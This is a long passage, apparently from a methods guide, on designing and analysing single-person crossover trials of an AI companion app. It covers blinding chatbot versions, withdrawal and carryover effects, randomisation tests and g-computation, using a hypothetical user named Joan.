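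Joan would get more practice at telling the versions apart than participants in this crossover, because she would switch many times. By the third pair of weeks, she would have a good idea of what each version is like. If she knew that every pair contained one week of each, she could identify the second week's version by recognising the first. Researchers can make guessing harder by not telling participants that the weeks are paired, or by randomising the order without pairs.

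### Do beliefs about AI have similar effects?

Few studies test whether beliefs about an AI system change how much people benefit from it, and their results are mixed. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which some players expected a computer game to contain AI that adapted to them. The game had no such AI, but expecting it improved their experience.

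*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports a more limited effect. People who believed that a computer mouse had AI support expected to perform better with it. They performed no better and rated its usability and the effort it required no differently, although their written comments suggested that they thought they had improved. Users get immediate evidence of how well a mouse works. The value of a companion, like that of a game, depends more on interpretation, so beliefs probably influence it more.

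Noticing a feature doesn't necessarily make people feel better. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and the other half one that didn't. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember, participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it. Most noticed the feature, but it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health, or on how much they liked the chatbot. In the model, even a p close to 1 adds little bias if the belief effect is close to zero. Perhaps people didn't expect a chatbot's memory to make them happier.

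But each of these participants had only one kind of chatbot, so nobody saw it lose its memory. Joan would notice at once if her companion forgot her sister's name every other week, and she might be hurt.

People may also notice a change and misidentify it. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants whose chatbot had no memory rated it 13 points more personalised if it was warm than if it was cold. Someone in a trial of warmth might therefore tell the researcher that the chatbot's memory had improved. The researcher would count this as a wrong guess, even though the participant had noticed the condition's effects.

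A trial of brain stimulation for depression, *Optimized multichannel 4 mA vs conventional transcranial direct current stimulation* (2026), gives another reason not to assume that unblinding explains a result. Patients who received the strongest stimulation tended to recognise it, probably because it caused more itching and tingling. But within that group, those who guessed correctly improved no more than those who didn't. This doesn't rule out an expectancy effect, but it makes a large one less likely.

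### Concealing the version of a chatbot

Researchers can conceal changes to a chatbot by varying its hidden instructions while keeping its name, appearance, speed and underlying model the same. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, did this with an exercise coach on WhatsApp. The coach changed weekly for six weeks, rotating through unempathetic, standard and especially empathetic versions, so that each participant could have every version twice. This design is closer to an n-of-1 trial than most chatbot studies are, but the researchers report averages across people instead of individual effects.

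The 13 people in the analysis had trouble telling the versions apart. Their average ratings of the coach's empathy were 4.6 for the unempathetic version, 4.8 for the standard one and 5.0 for the most empathetic, each with a margin of error of about 0.8. They walked about the same amount with all three, with no significant differences in average step count.

The study was too small to rule out an effect of empathy, but it illustrates why it is difficult to conceal which condition someone is in. If two versions are hard to tell apart, their effects may also be nearly the same, and people may notice the warmth of a version that is warm enough to improve their mood. A moderate difference in warmth may be the best compromise, and a short pilot can test whether people recognise it.

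Steering is harder for users to override than hidden instructions, and it leaves no written instruction for the chatbot to repeat if asked. But it doesn't make the versions hard to tell apart. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the warm chatbots as more like a friend and less like a tool than the cold ones, by 14 points on a 100-point scale, even though they never compared the two.

A trial of Woebot provides the best evidence that people may fail to recognise even a large technical difference. Campellone and colleagues gave 81 people a version that used generative AI and 79 people a version that followed fixed rules. After two weeks, 66% of the generative group correctly identified their version, compared with 34% of the fixed-rules group. If everyone chose one of the two versions, about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative one. Because this belief was equally common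 in both groups, it shouldn't have biased the comparison. Someone who saw only the 66% figure could wrongly conclude that the blinding had failed.

The Woebot result may not apply to Joan's trial. None of the participants had used Woebot before, and each tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. The generative version was also a heavily restricted system from 2023, and people could probably tell a current chatbot from a rule-based one more easily. Woebot's maker ran and funded the study, and it was too small to test for differences between the groups.

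Drug researchers have other ways to make guessing harder. *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice*, a European policy paper, describes *active placebos*, which cause noticeable physical effects but not the effect under study. Some psychedelic trials use niacin, a vitamin, as the active placebo. A chatbot trial could make a small, random change every week, such as a new greeting or slightly longer replies. Joan would then notice something different whether or not the warmth had changed. Researchers would first need to check that the small changes didn't themselves affect mood.

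Some psychedelic trials also tell participants that they may receive any of several kinds of drug. Similarly, *Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* suggests hiding the main hypothesis from participants where this is ethical. A researcher could tell Joan that the chatbot's style may change, which she needs to know to consent, without saying that the study is about warmth.

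### A plain chatbot as a third condition

A trial modeled on SAMSON could compare three conditions: a companion, a plain chatbot and no chatbot. Suppose Joan's mood averaged 6.3 with the companion, 6.2 with the plain chatbot and 5.9 with neither. Then 0.3 of the 0.4-point difference between the companion and no chatbot would also appear with the plain chatbot, and only 0.1 would depend on the companion.

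The 0.3 shouldn't be called a placebo effect. Unlike SAMSON's placebo tablets, which had no active ingredient, a plain chatbot still answers questions, responds to problems and fills an evening. Joan would also know immediately that it wasn't her companion, so she might expect less from it. A real placebo would have to look like the companion and raise the same expectations.

In their critique of Fang and colleagues' trial, Ophir and colleagues argue that a waiting list can't separate the effect of talking to any chatbot from the effect of talking to one about personal matters. They recommend comparing personal and non-personal conversations on the same chatbot. However, participants still know which kind of conversation they are having, and may guess that the personal ones are meant to help.

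There is no agreed placebo for a chatbot. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (2026) describes a planned review of the comparisons researchers have used so far. Adding a third condition to a twelve-week trial would also give Joan four weeks in each condition instead of six, so all her averages would be less precise.

### Asking for a guess each week

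Whichever comparison they use, researchers can ask participants every week which version they think they have, how sure they are and why. An answer like "it used more emojis" suggests that the participant identified the version by its style, whereas "I felt happier" may reflect a real benefit. *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice* also mentions asking participants what they expect.

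If Joan guesses which condition she is in before she rates her mood, the question may influence her rating, but if she guesses afterwards, her mood may influence the guess. One option is to ask on the second evening, straight after the rating, and again at the end of the week. A benefit that builds up over several days will have had less time to influence the early guess. Even so, the question will encourage her to look for clues.

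Suppose Joan guesses correctly in 9 of 12 weeks. This is only modest evidence that she can tell the versions apart, because she would do at least that well about 7% of the time by guessing at random. Her true chance of guessing correctly could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Three wrong guesses are also too few to estimate how her mood depends on the version when she is mistaken about which one she has.

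She can still use the formula to ask how large the belief effect would have to be to explain her whole result:

belief effect needed = observed difference / (2p − 1)

If the warm weeks were 0.8 points better and she guessed correctly 75% of the time, belief would have to raise her ratings by 1.6 points to explain the whole difference, which is large but possible. If she had been right in only 7 of the 12 weeks, it would have to raise them by 4.8 points on a scale of 0 to 10, which is hard to believe. She should repeat the calculation with higher values of p, because 12 guesses estimate it only roughly.

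### Outcomes that don't rely on self-report

Measurements that don't depend on Joan's answers, such as her calls to friends or the sleep her watch records, protect against reporting bias. Li and colleagues asked people to report their own step counts, although many phones record steps automatically.

These measurements don't protect against expectancy effects. If Joan sleeps badly because she expects a miserable week, the watch will record the lost sleep. She could also change her behaviour to fit what she thinks ought to happen in the trial, for example by phoning her sister more often in the weeks without the app.

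Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues gave participants the chance to say goodbye, partly to check what they said about their attachment. People who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100), so the two measures agreed to some extent. But people with warm and cold chatbots were about equally likely to say goodbye, even though warm chatbots left people sadder on average. This was partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye, perhaps out of politeness, curiosity or hope for a friendlier ending.

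If Joan's mood ratings were a point higher in weeks with the app while her sleep and her calls to friends stayed the same, she would have some reason to suspect reporting bias. But the app might improve her mood without affecting her sleep or her calls.

### Comparing a chatbot with none

Researchers can at least partly conceal which version of a chatbot someone has, but not whether they have one. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports a trial comparing chatbots with a waiting list. Its participants couldn't be blinded, but the research team didn't know who was in which group until the study ended. Joan can copy part of this by asking a friend to relabel her weeks "A" and "B" before someone else analyses the ratings. That prevents the analyst from favouring one answer, but Joan still knew which condition she was in when she gave the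 ratings.

In her trial p is 1, so the formula becomes

observed difference = true effect + belief effect

and no amount of extra data will separate the two. More pairs of weeks would only give her a more precise estimate of their sum. Zhao and colleagues gave even their comparison group one day without AI, which may have made the two groups' expectations more alike, but people still knew how long they had to go without it.

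*Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* warns that people who know they are in the treatment group may do better, while those who know they are in the comparison group may do worse. Both effects would exaggerate the treatment's benefit. In a trial of an AI companion, the bias could go either way. A user who looks forward to her evening chats may expect to feel worse without them, while one embarrassed by the habit may expect to feel better.

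Joan should therefore write down before the trial which weeks she expects to be better, and by how much. If she predicts that the app will raise her mood by one point and then records a difference of 0.8, her expectation could explain the whole result. It is a less likely explanation if she predicts a benefit but feels worse with the app, because expecting a benefit would usually raise her ratings.

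## When one period affects the next

Even with perfect blinding, a week with the app may change how Joan feels the week after. This carryover would be a problem because the trial compares her weeks as if each depended only on its own condition. *Anticipation*, an effect of a coming week on the present one, would cause the same problem.

Some of these effects make neighbouring weeks more alike, which shrinks the difference Joan measures. Others push the weeks apart and exaggerate it.

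| Route | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Lingering benefit | A comforting chat on Sunday still helps on Tuesday | Underestimates the app's benefit |
| Changed social habits | Joan revives a friendship in a week off and keeps it up when the app returns | Underestimates the app's harm to her social life |
| Attachment and withdrawal | She misses her companion during a week off | Overestimates the benefit |
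| Fading novelty | The app is most fun in the first days after a break | Overestimates the benefit of steady use |
| The chatbot's memory | A neutral version picks up the style of earlier warm chats | Underestimates the difference between versions |
| Anticipation | She dreads the Sunday when the app will go | Underestimates the benefit |

Several of these can happen at once. A lingering benefit and a withdrawal effect of the same size would cancel out, so Joan's estimate would be correct by chance.

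### When dependence looks like a benefit

Suppose Joan's mood would average 6.0 in the long run whether she kept the app or gave it up, but for the first week after she stops using it, she is restless and her mood averages 5.4. If she alternated weeks with and without the app, every week off would be one of these bad weeks, and the app would appear to raise her mood by 0.6 points. That difference would come entirely from the temporary discomfort of stopping. Adding more pairs of weeks would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

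Withdrawal can even hide harm. If the app lowered her mood to 5.7 for as long as she used it, the same trial would show a benefit of 0.3, although she would be better off after the first week without it.

The 0.6 is a correct estimate of how Joan will feel next week if she deletes the app today, but not of how she will feel in three months.

Caffeine researchers have the same difficulty. According to *Caffeine in cerebrovascular research*, withdrawal symptoms in regular users can start within 12 to 24 hours and last two to nine days. Yet most of the experiments reviewed in *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1* asked habitual users to abstain for 10 to 24 hours before a test, so coffee may seem to sharpen people's minds when it is only returning them to normal. Only six of the 63 studies in that review examined the problem directly. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 3* describes a better design, which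 compared steady caffeine use, a single dose and abstinence. Steady use had few lasting benefits for the brain activity the researchers measured.

Expectations may also contribute to withdrawal symptoms. *Caffeine as a context-dependent metabolic, perceptual, and recovery modulator in exercise* cites evidence that decaffeinated coffee eases withdrawal symptoms in people who think it contains caffeine. Joan's restlessness could come partly from expecting to be restless.

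### How people react to losing a companion

The best evidence that companion users can suffer something like withdrawal comes from changes that companies imposed on them. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role play without warning, and its companions began answering advances with "let's change the subject". In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. The daily share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, with one exception. No similar rise occurred at the same time the previous year or after a different Replika update.

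The data end in February, so the reaction may have lasted longer. They also describe posts rather than people. An angry post about a refund doesn't measure the writer's mood, and users who were coping well had less reason to post.

In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, users rated their expected mourning at 64 for their companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for their favourite brand. They expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing their favourite app, which suggests that they distinguished mourning from disappointment. But people may be wrong about how they would feel.

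Something similar happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate their feelings in a public campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities, but Lai's figures suggest some users also had practical complaints.

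Reactions also depend on the user and the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of the two events in which Replika users showed more sadness and other signs of loss than ChatGPT users. In both groups, people who called the chatbot an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health. The amount of withdrawal during a week off could therefore range from none to a lot, depending on the user.

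Joan's weeks off should be easier than these losses, because she chooses them and knows the same companion will return. Lai found that losing the choice was itself a major grievance. Warning people may also help, since *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a finding that users felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive AI conversation would end, particularly if they were strongly attached.

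Planned breaks from social media are more like Joan's, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* cites an earlier study in which people who gave up social media for a week reported more craving and boredom, and about 60% lapsed at least once. The one-week restriction tested in the paper itself didn't increase people's desire to use the sites.

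Lapses can distort the comparison as well as weaken it. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers describe quitting Character.AI and returning days or weeks later, often when their mood got worse. If Joan also returned to the app when her mood got worse, the trial couldn't show how she would have felt without it on those evenings.

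To look for withdrawal, Joan could ask herself every night, in both conditions, whether she had felt restless that day. She could adapt the question from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which includes questions on whether people could imagine becoming restless or irritable if someone prohibited them from using their companion. If her restlessness and low mood peaked on the second evening of each week off and had gone by the sixth, withdrawal would be a plausible explanation. If her mood fell steadily all week, she would have more reason to think a benefit was wearing off.

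### Two weeks without AI

The clearest evidence that giving up a chatbot can affect people after the break ends comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They assigned 306 ChatGPT users to 14 days without AI assistants and 319 to one day. All 625 completed a survey beforehand and were invited to answer four more during the main study and a final one two weeks later, when they were free to use AI again. The final survey was answered by 442 people. Short daily questions covered mood and social contact.

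During the study, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues found that the two-week group was still less lonely at the follow-up, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). The larger figure doesn't show that the effect grew, because the first figure averages over several surveys, including some from early in the two weeks, while the second comes from a single survey and a smaller sample.

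The differences in competence and autonomy appeared only at the follow-up and were of similar size (0.18 standard deviations each). The effect on mood was still not significant.

There are several possible reasons for the lasting difference in loneliness:

- **New social habits.** The two-week group may have kept up the extra socialising that they began during the fortnight. Time spent socialising after one week, and satisfaction with it, statistically accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. But the researchers didn't randomise how much people socialised, so people who were becoming less lonely anyway may have gone out more.
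- **Less use of AI afterwards.** People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, although ChatGPT's records showed no clear difference. If they had really cut down, the follow-up would partly measure their current use instead of a leftover effect of the fortnight.
- **Dropout.** The follow-up survey reached 76% of the two-week group but only 66% of the one-day group. The researchers' reanalysis for dropout covered the end of the fortnight. People who answer a sixth survey about loneliness may also differ from those who don't.

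Lasting effects like these make washouts difficult to plan. If the whole reduction in loneliness lasted through the next fortnight, a trial that alternated fortnights with and without AI would show no difference between them, even though giving up AI had made the person less lonely. A two-week washout would also be too short.

The second explanation matters for Joan because her protocol requires her to use the app on at least five evenings in each app week. If loneliness stayed low only because people kept avoiding AI, hers should rise again when she returns to the app, and carryover would be a smaller problem for her.

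Some participants used AI when they were supposed to avoid it, which probably made the effects look smaller. Among those who finished the main study, 81% of the two-week group avoided AI throughout, compared with 92% of the one-day group.

How far the results apply to companions is less clear. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations. Participants went without ChatGPT's help for two weeks, and some asked friends or colleagues instead. Joan confides in her app, so without it she might have more reason to ring her sister, or she might spend the week missing it.

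Chatbot use might also change habits in ways that last after the use stops. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. In two of the three groups, participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice. If that reluctance continued into Joan's weeks off, she would be lonelier in those weeks than if she had never used the app, and the comparison would hide some of the app's harm. But all three groups used a chatbot, so something else about the study could have caused the decline.

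### Novelty and memory

A chatbot's effect can change as the user gets used to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, people found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference shrank over the month. A new user who tested both versions might find a large difference in her first pair of weeks and almost none in her sixth pair. The average across all pairs would exaggerate the difference she could expect later.

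Familiarity can also improve people's view of a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues' participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. In Kirk and colleagues' longer trial, however, people felt less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it as the weeks passed. A person's responses in the first few days may therefore be a poor predictor of their responses in the fourth week.

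Joan has used her companion for a year, so she is past this stage, but her breaks could make it feel new again. If the first two or three evenings after each break were unusually enjoyable, the trial would overestimate what she gets from using the app every week. She could check by comparing the start and end of her weeks with the app.

The chatbot's memory creates a separate problem in a trial of two versions. Suppose a researcher gives Joan a warm version one week and a neutral version the next, and both versions can read her earlier conversations. The neutral version may stop being neutral by imitating the affectionate style it finds there or referring to a joke from the warm week.

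The researcher could erase the chatbot's memory before every period, but Joan would have to introduce herself again each time and would easily notice the switch. Giving each version its own memory avoids mixing the styles, but Joan could still notice the switch when one version had no record of what she told the other. The researcher could instead write a short summary of her life before the trial and give both versions the same text throughout. Both would then have facts such as her sister's name, but no record of earlier conversations. Akbulut and colleagues did something similar in one group, giving the chatbot the same summary of each person's answers to an initial questionnaire every day.

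In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions came to reveal personal information faster than people whose chatbot didn't, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. A fixed summary could therefore remove part of what makes a real companion attractive. Resetting the memory of a companion that someone already loves would be worse, because it could cause the grief that Replika's users described.

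Resetting the chatbot doesn't erase Joan's own memory. Kirk and colleagues found that people's views of the chatbot as a friend or a tool seemed to settle within the first week and stay stable. If Joan comes to see her chatbot as a friend while using a warm version, she may still treat it as one after switching to the neutral version.

### Dreading the next week off

Every Friday, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. This *separation distress* rose by an average of 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

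This result may be a sign of anticipation, but the question also meant something different that week, because the conversations were ending for good, whereas earlier they were only pausing until Monday. The result suggests that the prospect of losing a chatbot can affect people while they still have it, but it doesn't show that their general mood fell.

Kirk and colleagues' participants faced that prospect once, but Joan faces it in every pair. Suppose she alternates weeks with and without the app. Suppose also that dread lowers her mood by 0.7 points on the last two evenings of each week with the app, and looking forward to its return raises her mood by 0.7 points on the last two evenings of each week without it. Each effect changes a weekly average by 0.2 points, so together they would reduce the app's apparent benefit by 0.4 points, which is as large as Joan's whole estimate.

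The simplest way to prevent anticipation is for the participant not to know what comes next. Bojinov and colleagues point out that a ride-hailing passenger can't react to the next hour's price without knowing it, so the design of the experiment rules out anticipation. Joan could ask her friend to toss the coin and tell her the result only on Sunday night, after she has rated her mood. But this protects only the week before each pair, because once she has spent the first week of a pair with the app, she knows the second will be without it.

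If she instead tossed a separate coin for every week, she would have only a 27% chance of getting exactly four weeks of each condition in an eight-week trial, and she might have the app for three or four weeks in a row. Keeping the order secret until Sunday night could also spare her a few days of dread but make Monday worse, given the finding that a warning reduces feelings of loss.

### How much of a benefit the trial would miss

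Suppose the app raises Joan's mood by a full point throughout every week with it. After she stops, the benefit fades by half every three days. On each day without the app, the share that remains is

share remaining = 0.5^(days since stopping / half-life)

The remaining benefit falls from 79% on the first evening to 20% on the seventh, and averages 44% over the week. The difference between her weeks with and without the app is therefore only 0.56 points, or 56% of the true effect.

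If she excludes the first four days of each week off, she still has an average of 25% of the benefit over the remaining three, so the trial recovers 75% of it. The table shows the same calculation for other half-lives and for three-week periods.

| Half-life of the benefit | One-week periods | One-week periods, first 4 days off dropped | Three-week periods | Three-week periods, first 7 days off dropped |
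|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | 98% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 3 days | 56% | 75% | 82% | 95% |
| 7 days | 31% | 45% | 60% | 74% |
| 14 days | 18% | 26% | 39% | 50% |

If the app's effect had a 14-day half-life, an app that improved Joan's mood by one point would appear to improve it by less than 0.2 points. No reasonable number of pairs would correct this, because the benefit carries over into the weeks she is using for comparison.

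These figures assume that every period without the app follows one with it. Joan's random order did slightly better because her third week was her second in a row without the app, so less of the benefit was left. Her order would recover 65% of the effect with a three-day half-life and 24% with a 14-day half-life.

### Washouts and longer periods

In a drug trial, the patient can take nothing for several days between two treatments. Joan has no such neutral state, because not using the app is one of her two conditions. Her only option for a washout is to drop days from the analysis.

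Dropping days makes the estimate less precise. Under the assumptions used earlier for a six-pair trial, keeping only the last three days of each week off would widen the 95% interval from about ±1.1 points to ±1.3. If the benefit had a three-day half-life, the measured effect would grow by a third and the interval by about a fifth, so Joan would be only slightly better able to detect the benefit, but her estimate of its size would be less biased.

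Dropping the early days as a washout makes the app look better if its benefit is still fading, but worse if those days are bad because Joan misses the app. She can't reliably use the direction of the shift to tell the two apart, because dropping those four days would typically shift a six-pair estimate by about 0.3 points by chance alone. A lingering benefit with the three-day half-life would shift it by only 0.19.

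Longer periods solve both problems if the effects fade quickly enough. If each period lasted three weeks and the first week's data were dropped, a week of withdrawal would not affect the result. But four pairs would take 24 weeks, and Joan would have to manage three weeks at a time without her companion. Attached users might drop out, leaving mostly people who hardly miss the app.

A researcher could also keep all the days and model past exposure. The analysis could include the number of days since Joan last used the app, or it could use g-computation, which estimates her outcomes under sequences of conditions that she didn't follow. But it is hard to tell from her data how fast the effect fades. Her estimate of 0.4 points could come from a true effect of 0.6 with a three-day half-life or 1.7 with a 14-day half-life. Unless she knows the half-life from elsewhere, the model's assumptions largely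 determine the estimated effect.

Analyzing very long carryover requires even stronger assumptions. Piccininni and colleagues don't cover cases in which a person's whole treatment history directly affects every outcome. They cite work by Liang and Recht that does, but it assumes that the effects of different days add up and that each day's effect fades in the same way throughout the trial. The second assumption would fail if the companion became less novel or the user became more attached.

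### Testing for carryover and anticipation

Joan's results allow a rough test for carryover. Her mood averaged 6.1 in the three weeks without the app that came right after a week with it, and 5.2 in the one that came after a week without it. A lingering benefit would produce a gap like this, but the 5.2 comes from the single bad week that might have been due to work. If her weekly averages vary by chance as much as the earlier calculations assumed, a gap at least this large would be quite common without any carryover.

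Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, provide more formal tests. They apply the logic of the basic randomisation test to the previous period's condition instead of the current one. For Joan, a simple version would work like this:

1. She tosses a separate coin for every week, because the method requires independent tosses.
2. Before starting, she chooses how long she thinks carryover lasts, for example two days.
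3. She takes the even-numbered weeks and drops the first two days of each.
4. She compares her mood in those that followed a week with the app and those that followed a week without it.
5. She repeats the comparison for every way the coins for the odd-numbered weeks could have landed.

If carryover ends within two days, the odd-numbered weeks' coins can't have affected the ratings she kept, so an unusually large difference is evidence that carryover lasts longer. She can then test four days, then six, and stop at the first length the test doesn't reject. Every rejected length is too short, but the length where she stops isn't an estimate of how long carryover lasts, because she may have had too little data to reject it.

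An eight-week trial would certainly give her too little data. Only four coin flips matter, so there are 16 possible results, and even a one-sided test can't give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625. She needs at least ten weeks for a p-value below 0.05 to be possible.

The test for carryover is unlikely to reach significance even in twelve weeks. With a one-point benefit and a three-day half-life, an average of 0.33 points would remain from the third day of a week off onward. Weeks with the app would show no carryover, because she already has the full benefit in them. The average difference would therefore be about 0.17 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so she could conclude almost nothing from a result that isn't significant.

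Liu and Zhong's simulations of these tests use at least 28 independently randomised blocks, which would take Joan more than six months at one block a week. Liu and Zhong also warn that effects at different delays can offset each other. For example, two days of withdrawal followed by several days of calm could cancel out, leaving no overall effect for the test to detect.

Their main test, which checks whether the treatment has any effect, has a similar problem if carryover lasts a week. Joan would have to group her weeks into fortnights, keep only those in which both weeks had the same condition, and drop the first week of each. On average, half of her fortnights would qualify. She would need at least five to reach significance at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test, and a twelve-week trial has only an 11% chance of producing that many.

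The test for anticipation checks whether outcomes just before a possible change are related to the condition that comes next. It keeps the coin tosses fixed up to a chosen week and redraws the later ones. Each comparison depends mainly on the last rating before two possible schedules diverge, so a few months of weekly periods provide very little usable data. Joan still needs to consider anticipation, because the carryover test assumes there is none and may be invalid if she knows the schedule and dreads her weeks off. Concealing each toss until Sunday night is more useful than testing for anticipation afterwards.

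Bojinov and colleagues suggest running a series of experiments to find out how long carryover lasts. A ride-hailing company can do that in a few weeks, but Joan would need years, so she should choose a washout before the trial, using whatever is known about similar users, and report the result with and without it. She shouldn't use the carryover test to choose the washout and then test the app's effect on the same ratings. Liu and Zhong found that this caused few extra false positives in their simulations, but they have no proof that it is safe in general.

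### When the change lasts

None of these remedies works if the app changes Joan's life permanently. If she makes a close friend during her second week off, that friendship will improve every later week, with or without the app. If she gradually stops seeing people because her companion is easier company, a week without it won't bring them back. In either case, comparing her later weeks on and off the app would only show how the app affects her after the change.

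To study a lasting change, researchers need a *parallel-group trial*, in which some people keep using a companion, others give it up, and nobody switches back. Effects that build up or persist then can't carry over from one condition to the other. If researchers measure mood every week for several months, they can also see whether people who gave up their companions feel worse for only a week or two. That would distinguish temporary withdrawal from the loss of a real benefit, at least on average.

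But such a trial can't estimate the effect on Joan herself. It would also be hard to keep the groups' chatbot use different for long. Of the 439 Character.AI users who returned for the second survey in *Living with AI Companions*, about a year after the first, 108 had stopped using chatbots on their own. Some people told to quit would start again, which would also shrink the difference between the groups.

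Joan could end her trial with a long break from the app, perhaps six weeks. If her mood fell in the first week and then returned to its usual level, she would have some reason to think her earlier weeks off had measured withdrawal. One break gives her only one comparison, and a recovery in weeks two to six might have more to do with the arrival of summer. But a long break would let her see what happens to her mood after the seventh day, which alternating weeks almost never do.

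## Analysing and reporting one person's result

Joan got her estimate of 0.4 points by subtracting her average mood without the app from her average mood with it. This subtraction is her *estimator*, the calculation that turns her data into an estimate. The *estimand* is the quantity she wants to estimate, and she has more than one to choose from.

Piccininni and colleagues propose an estimand suited to deciding whether to keep or delete an app. It compares Joan's expected mood on a given day if she had used the app every day of the trial so far with her expected mood if she had not used it at all. "Expected" means the average over imaginary people who are exactly like Joan on the first day but experience different chance events afterwards. They call this quantity the U-CATE, a conditional average treatment effect in which U stands for everything about Joan at the start that continues to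 affect her mood.

### When subtracting averages is enough

As noted earlier, this simple difference is unbiased if each evening's mood depends only on that day's condition, Joan's lasting characteristics and passing luck. The app's effect is then the same throughout the trial, and a short formula gives the precision of the estimate:

variance of the difference = σ² / (t × α × (1 − α))

Here σ is the standard deviation of her ratings within a condition, t is the number of ratings and α is the share that fall on days with the app. An even split gives the smallest variance. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and 56 ratings, the standard error is 0.40 for an even split and 0.46 if she has the app on 14 days. But the formula treats the ratings as independent. With the autocorrelation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the standard error for an even split is about 0.52.

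Joan can partly check these assumptions. If they hold, her ratings shouldn't drift over time within one condition. Her weekly averages rise by about 0.01 points a week in the weeks with the app and 0.05 in the weeks without it. This is reassuring, but with four weeks in each condition, she could easily miss a drift of 0.3 points a week, or about 2 points over the whole trial. Piccininni and colleagues warn that this check often misses real problems.

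*The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles* (Senn, 2024) recommends analysing a paired design like Joan's using only the difference within each pair. Slow drift then mostly cancels, and the daily ratings don't need to be independent. Joan's average difference is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.23. With so few differences, the multiplier for the standard error is 3.18, which gives a 95% interval from −0.35 to 1.15. Even this interval may be too narrow, because her differences varied less than expected from the earlier assumptions.

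### Adding trends, autocorrelation and carryover

In Piccininni and colleagues' framework, a *trend* comes from something that changes over time, affects mood and isn't affected by the treatment, such as lengthening days. If Joan has recorded the cause, she can include it in a regression. Otherwise she can include time itself, as a straight line or as a term for each day of the week. Konigorski and colleagues suggest also letting the treatment's effect change over time, which would show whether Joan was getting used to the app. But each addition leaves less information for estimating the noise. If she models her eight weekly averages with a baseline, an app effect, a trend and a changing app effect, she has to estimate four quantities, which leaves only four averages' worth of information for the noise.

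Autocorrelation can arise in two ways. A four-day cold can lower Joan's mood ratings on all four days, or a bad mood on Monday can keep her awake and so cause a bad mood on Tuesday. The correlation between neighbouring days may look the same in both cases, but the analysis should differ. The cold makes the estimate of the app's effect less certain without making the effect last longer. If one day's mood affects the next, any effect the app has on Monday's mood carries over to Tuesday.

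Suppose the app raises Joan's mood by 0.4 points on the evening she uses it, and 30% of any lift carries over to the next evening. The difference in mood between using it every day and never using it is 0.4 points on the first evening and 0.52 on the second, and it levels off at 0.4/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.57. A regression that includes the previous night's mood would give a coefficient of 0.4 for the app, which is the effect of one evening's use. If Joan took that as the answer to her question, she would underestimate the effect of steady use.

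Dropping days to allow for carryover also complicates the model, because Konigorski and colleagues point out that it must still count those days in the time between ratings. If Joan leaves out the first two evenings of a week, the next rating is three days after the last one she kept. If ratings one day apart have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between these two should be 0.3³, or about 0.03.

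These refinements matter less when effects end quickly. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, a review of methods, cites an evaluation in which all the analysis methods tested performed well if there was no carryover and no treatment dependence.

### G-computation

When effects pass from one day to the next through several variables, a single regression coefficient can't give the effect of steady use. *G-computation* uses the data to build a simulation of Joan's days and then runs it with the app always on and always off. The steps are:

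1. Joan decides what can affect what. Having the app might affect how many people she talks to, and both might affect her mood, along with her mood the night before.
2. She fits an equation for each variable that changes during the trial, using her own data.
3. She starts from the real values on the first day and simulates the next day with the app, first the number of people and then her mood. She feeds these results into the following day and continues to the end.
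4. She runs the simulation again without the app.
5. She subtracts the second set of moods from the first, day by day. Because each run includes random luck, she averages the differences over several hundred runs.
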